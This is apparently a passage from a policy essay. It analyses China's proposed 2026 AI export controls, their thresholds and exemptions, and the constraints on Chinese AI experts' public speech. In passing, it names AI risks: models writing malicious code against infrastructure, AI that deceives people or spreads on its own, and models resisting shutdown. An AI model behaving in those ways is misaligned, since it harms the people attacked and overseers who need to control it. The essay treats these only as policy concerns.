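On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed to ban exports of six AI technologies and require licences to export another seventeen, according to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. The ministries asked for comments until 15 November, and the plan was still a proposal in early December, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). But companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since the day the plan was announced.

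The bans would cover AI that writes malicious code able to attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). They would also cover models trained on "core data", the government's term for the most sensitive Chinese data, and capable agents for use in places like defence networks.

A company would need a licence to export the weights, source code or other core technology of a leading model. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a model would qualify in any of three ways:

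1. Its developer used at least 10²⁶ calculations to train it. By ChinaTalk's account, no released Chinese model had reached this level by 20 October, and the largest had used about a fifth as many.
2. It has at least two trillion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Four Chinese models did, including Kimi K3.
3. It ranks in the world's top ten on some measure, which could be performance, safety, training efficiency or how much people use it.

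The first threshold came from abroad. President Biden used the same number in his 2023 order on AI, and California uses it in its AI safety law. TC260 had left thresholds of this kind out of all three of its frameworks, so finding one in a trade rule is striking. But the ministries would use it to decide what may leave the country, and a company could still build and run a model above the threshold in China without showing anyone that it is safe.

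The commerce ministry gave safety as its first reason for the AI controls. In a published interview, its spokesperson cited the "inherent and secondary" risks that Xi had mentioned in July, and said the controls would keep attack tools away from non-state actors and ensure that AI always stays under human control. The IDAIS scientists had raised similar concerns in London a few months earlier. Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and others warned there that non-state actors with little technical skill would acquire some of the cyberattack abilities of states within a year, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). They urged governments to work together against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse, and the October proposal also bans exports of certain technologies involving pathogens. However, in May Scott Bessent had focused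 his plans for talks with China on non-state actors, and the summer's attacks had made the danger obvious to everyone.

Much of the proposal makes little sense as a safety measure. Efficient training and wide use make a model commercially valuable, but they do not make it dangerous. The same announcement covers twelve solar technologies, which raise no fears about loss of control. Chinese analysts in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) said that one purpose was to stop core technologies from leaving China.

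Safety played no obvious part in an earlier change to the same list. In 2020 China added algorithms to it after the first Trump administration tried to force the sale of TikTok, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). A more recent case probably influenced the new rules, which require companies to register any change that puts listed Chinese AI technology under foreign control. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore, and a security review led by the NDRC later undid the deal. ChinaTalk points out that Xi has treated the protection of intellectual property as part of national security since at least 2020, so he may not see two separate motives.

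The exemptions are the best way to tell the motives apart. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) notes that foreigners could still use controlled models through an online interface. That suits either motive, because the developer keeps its secrets and can cut off a customer who misbehaves. But nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it. The Oxford statement called for governments to register open-source copies too, so that they could see new risks emerging. The Chinese ministries propose to give open-source releases an automatic licence and to exempt whatever is already public. Under this proposal, a company could give a restricted model to the whole world more easily than it could sell the model's technology privately to one foreign buyer.

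The licensing rules seem to protect the strategy of Chinese companies, which have won users around the world by giving models away while keeping their training data and training code to themselves. The rules are hard to explain as caution about dangerous models, and protecting know-how is not their only aim, since an open model reveals a good deal about how it works. The exception is the ban on attack tools, which seems to reflect a real fear of misuse.

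Ding and Anderson report that after the proposal, Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of their latest models, and Alibaba released its newest Qwen model without the weights. Changed conduct is the strongest kind of result, and the companies gave something up to make these changes. But Z.AI had already carried out security reviews before it opened its GLM-5.3 model in August, two months before the announcement, and Alibaba may just want customers to pay. Kendra Schaefer had pointed out in DigiChina's forum that the rising cost of training makes closed models more tempting. The commerce ministry says it had research institutes and industry groups assess the list and listened to major companies, but it names none of them. Xue's committee belongs to the science ministry, which co-wrote the proposal, so somebody may have asked for its opinion, but the published text can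 be explained without that.

### What experts can't say

Most of these experts work in institutions that the Party runs. University presidents are usually Party officials, as Singer and colleagues note, and they keep research in line with national goals. The Party's disciplinary rules also forbid members to "improperly discuss" the central leadership's major policies in public. Private remarks can be risky too. In September 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had detained Zhu Hengpeng, a prominent economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, after he criticised Xi's economic policy in a private chat group.

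None of the seven experts most active abroad is known to have been punished for warning about AI. But even if no AI researcher is arrested, a scholar can learn from Zhu's case that it would be reckless to say in public that the leadership is letting DeepSeek take unacceptable risks, and much safer to say that humanity faces a common challenge.

Foreign contacts create a second problem. China widened its counter-espionage law in 2023 to cover any documents or data that bear on national security, without clearly defining them. A scientist who discusses the weaknesses of a Chinese model with a British colleague can't be sure what the law allows. People who handle state secrets also need permission to travel, so an expert who becomes more useful in Beijing may be less free to attend the meetings that made him useful. His opponents at home can also easily portray a proposal to slow down frontier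 AI as an American attempt to stay ahead.

These limits affect what the joint statements leave out. The Oxford, Beijing and Venice texts deal with AI that deceives people, spreads on its own or helps terrorists. None of them mentions governments that use AI to censor or watch their own citizens, although Colville points out that some safety specialists count this among the catastrophic risks. Chinese scientists could hardly have signed a text that did. The agreement between Chinese and Western scientists is real, but it covers only subjects acceptable to the Chinese government.

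Self-censorship also makes it difficult to know what the experts believe. Fu Ying and Zhang Linghan may have been giving their honest opinions when Fu defended open-source models in Paris and Zhang said that China could do without a single AI law for now, but both would probably have said the same if they had disagreed.

### What secrecy does to the evidence

Secrecy hides the experts' failures as well as their successes. If a minister read a warning from Xue and changed his mind, outsiders would probably never learn of it, or of the twenty reports he ignored. The lack of public evidence is therefore consistent with the experts having a lot of influence or very little.

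But rules are harder to hide than briefings, which can stay secret for decades. Companies have to know about a rule before they can obey it. If the government had made every developer test its models for resistance to shutdown, the companies, their lawyers and the foreign press would have noticed. So the absence of such a rule is much better evidence against the experts' influence than the absence of a memo. Secret influence is most likely in the wording of speeches and the order in which officials take up problems, where it leaves the fewest traces.

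Researchers try to fill the gaps with interviews, and Singer and colleagues conducted dozens. These accounts may overstate the experts' influence, because founders like to take credit and a reputation for influence in Beijing brings invitations and funding. The sample is also skewed, because the experts willing to talk to foreign researchers are the ones with foreign contacts, and a CAC official who discarded their proposal is unlikely to give an interview about it.

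The organisers of dialogues have similar incentives. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account from FAR.AI, which helped to run the first IDAIS meeting, describes how scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads in Beijing in March 2024. It reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm". This may have been sincere, but it may also have been politeness towards distinguished guests. Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of 01.AI, was there, and his company later signed the Seoul commitments but had not kept them by October 2025.

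Interviews can also understate an expert's role. In China, the top leader is supposed to be the source of good ideas, so an adviser who gave Xi an idea would be unwise to tell a foreigner. Arbatov and his colleagues could describe what they had told Gorbachev because Soviet politics had opened up by then.
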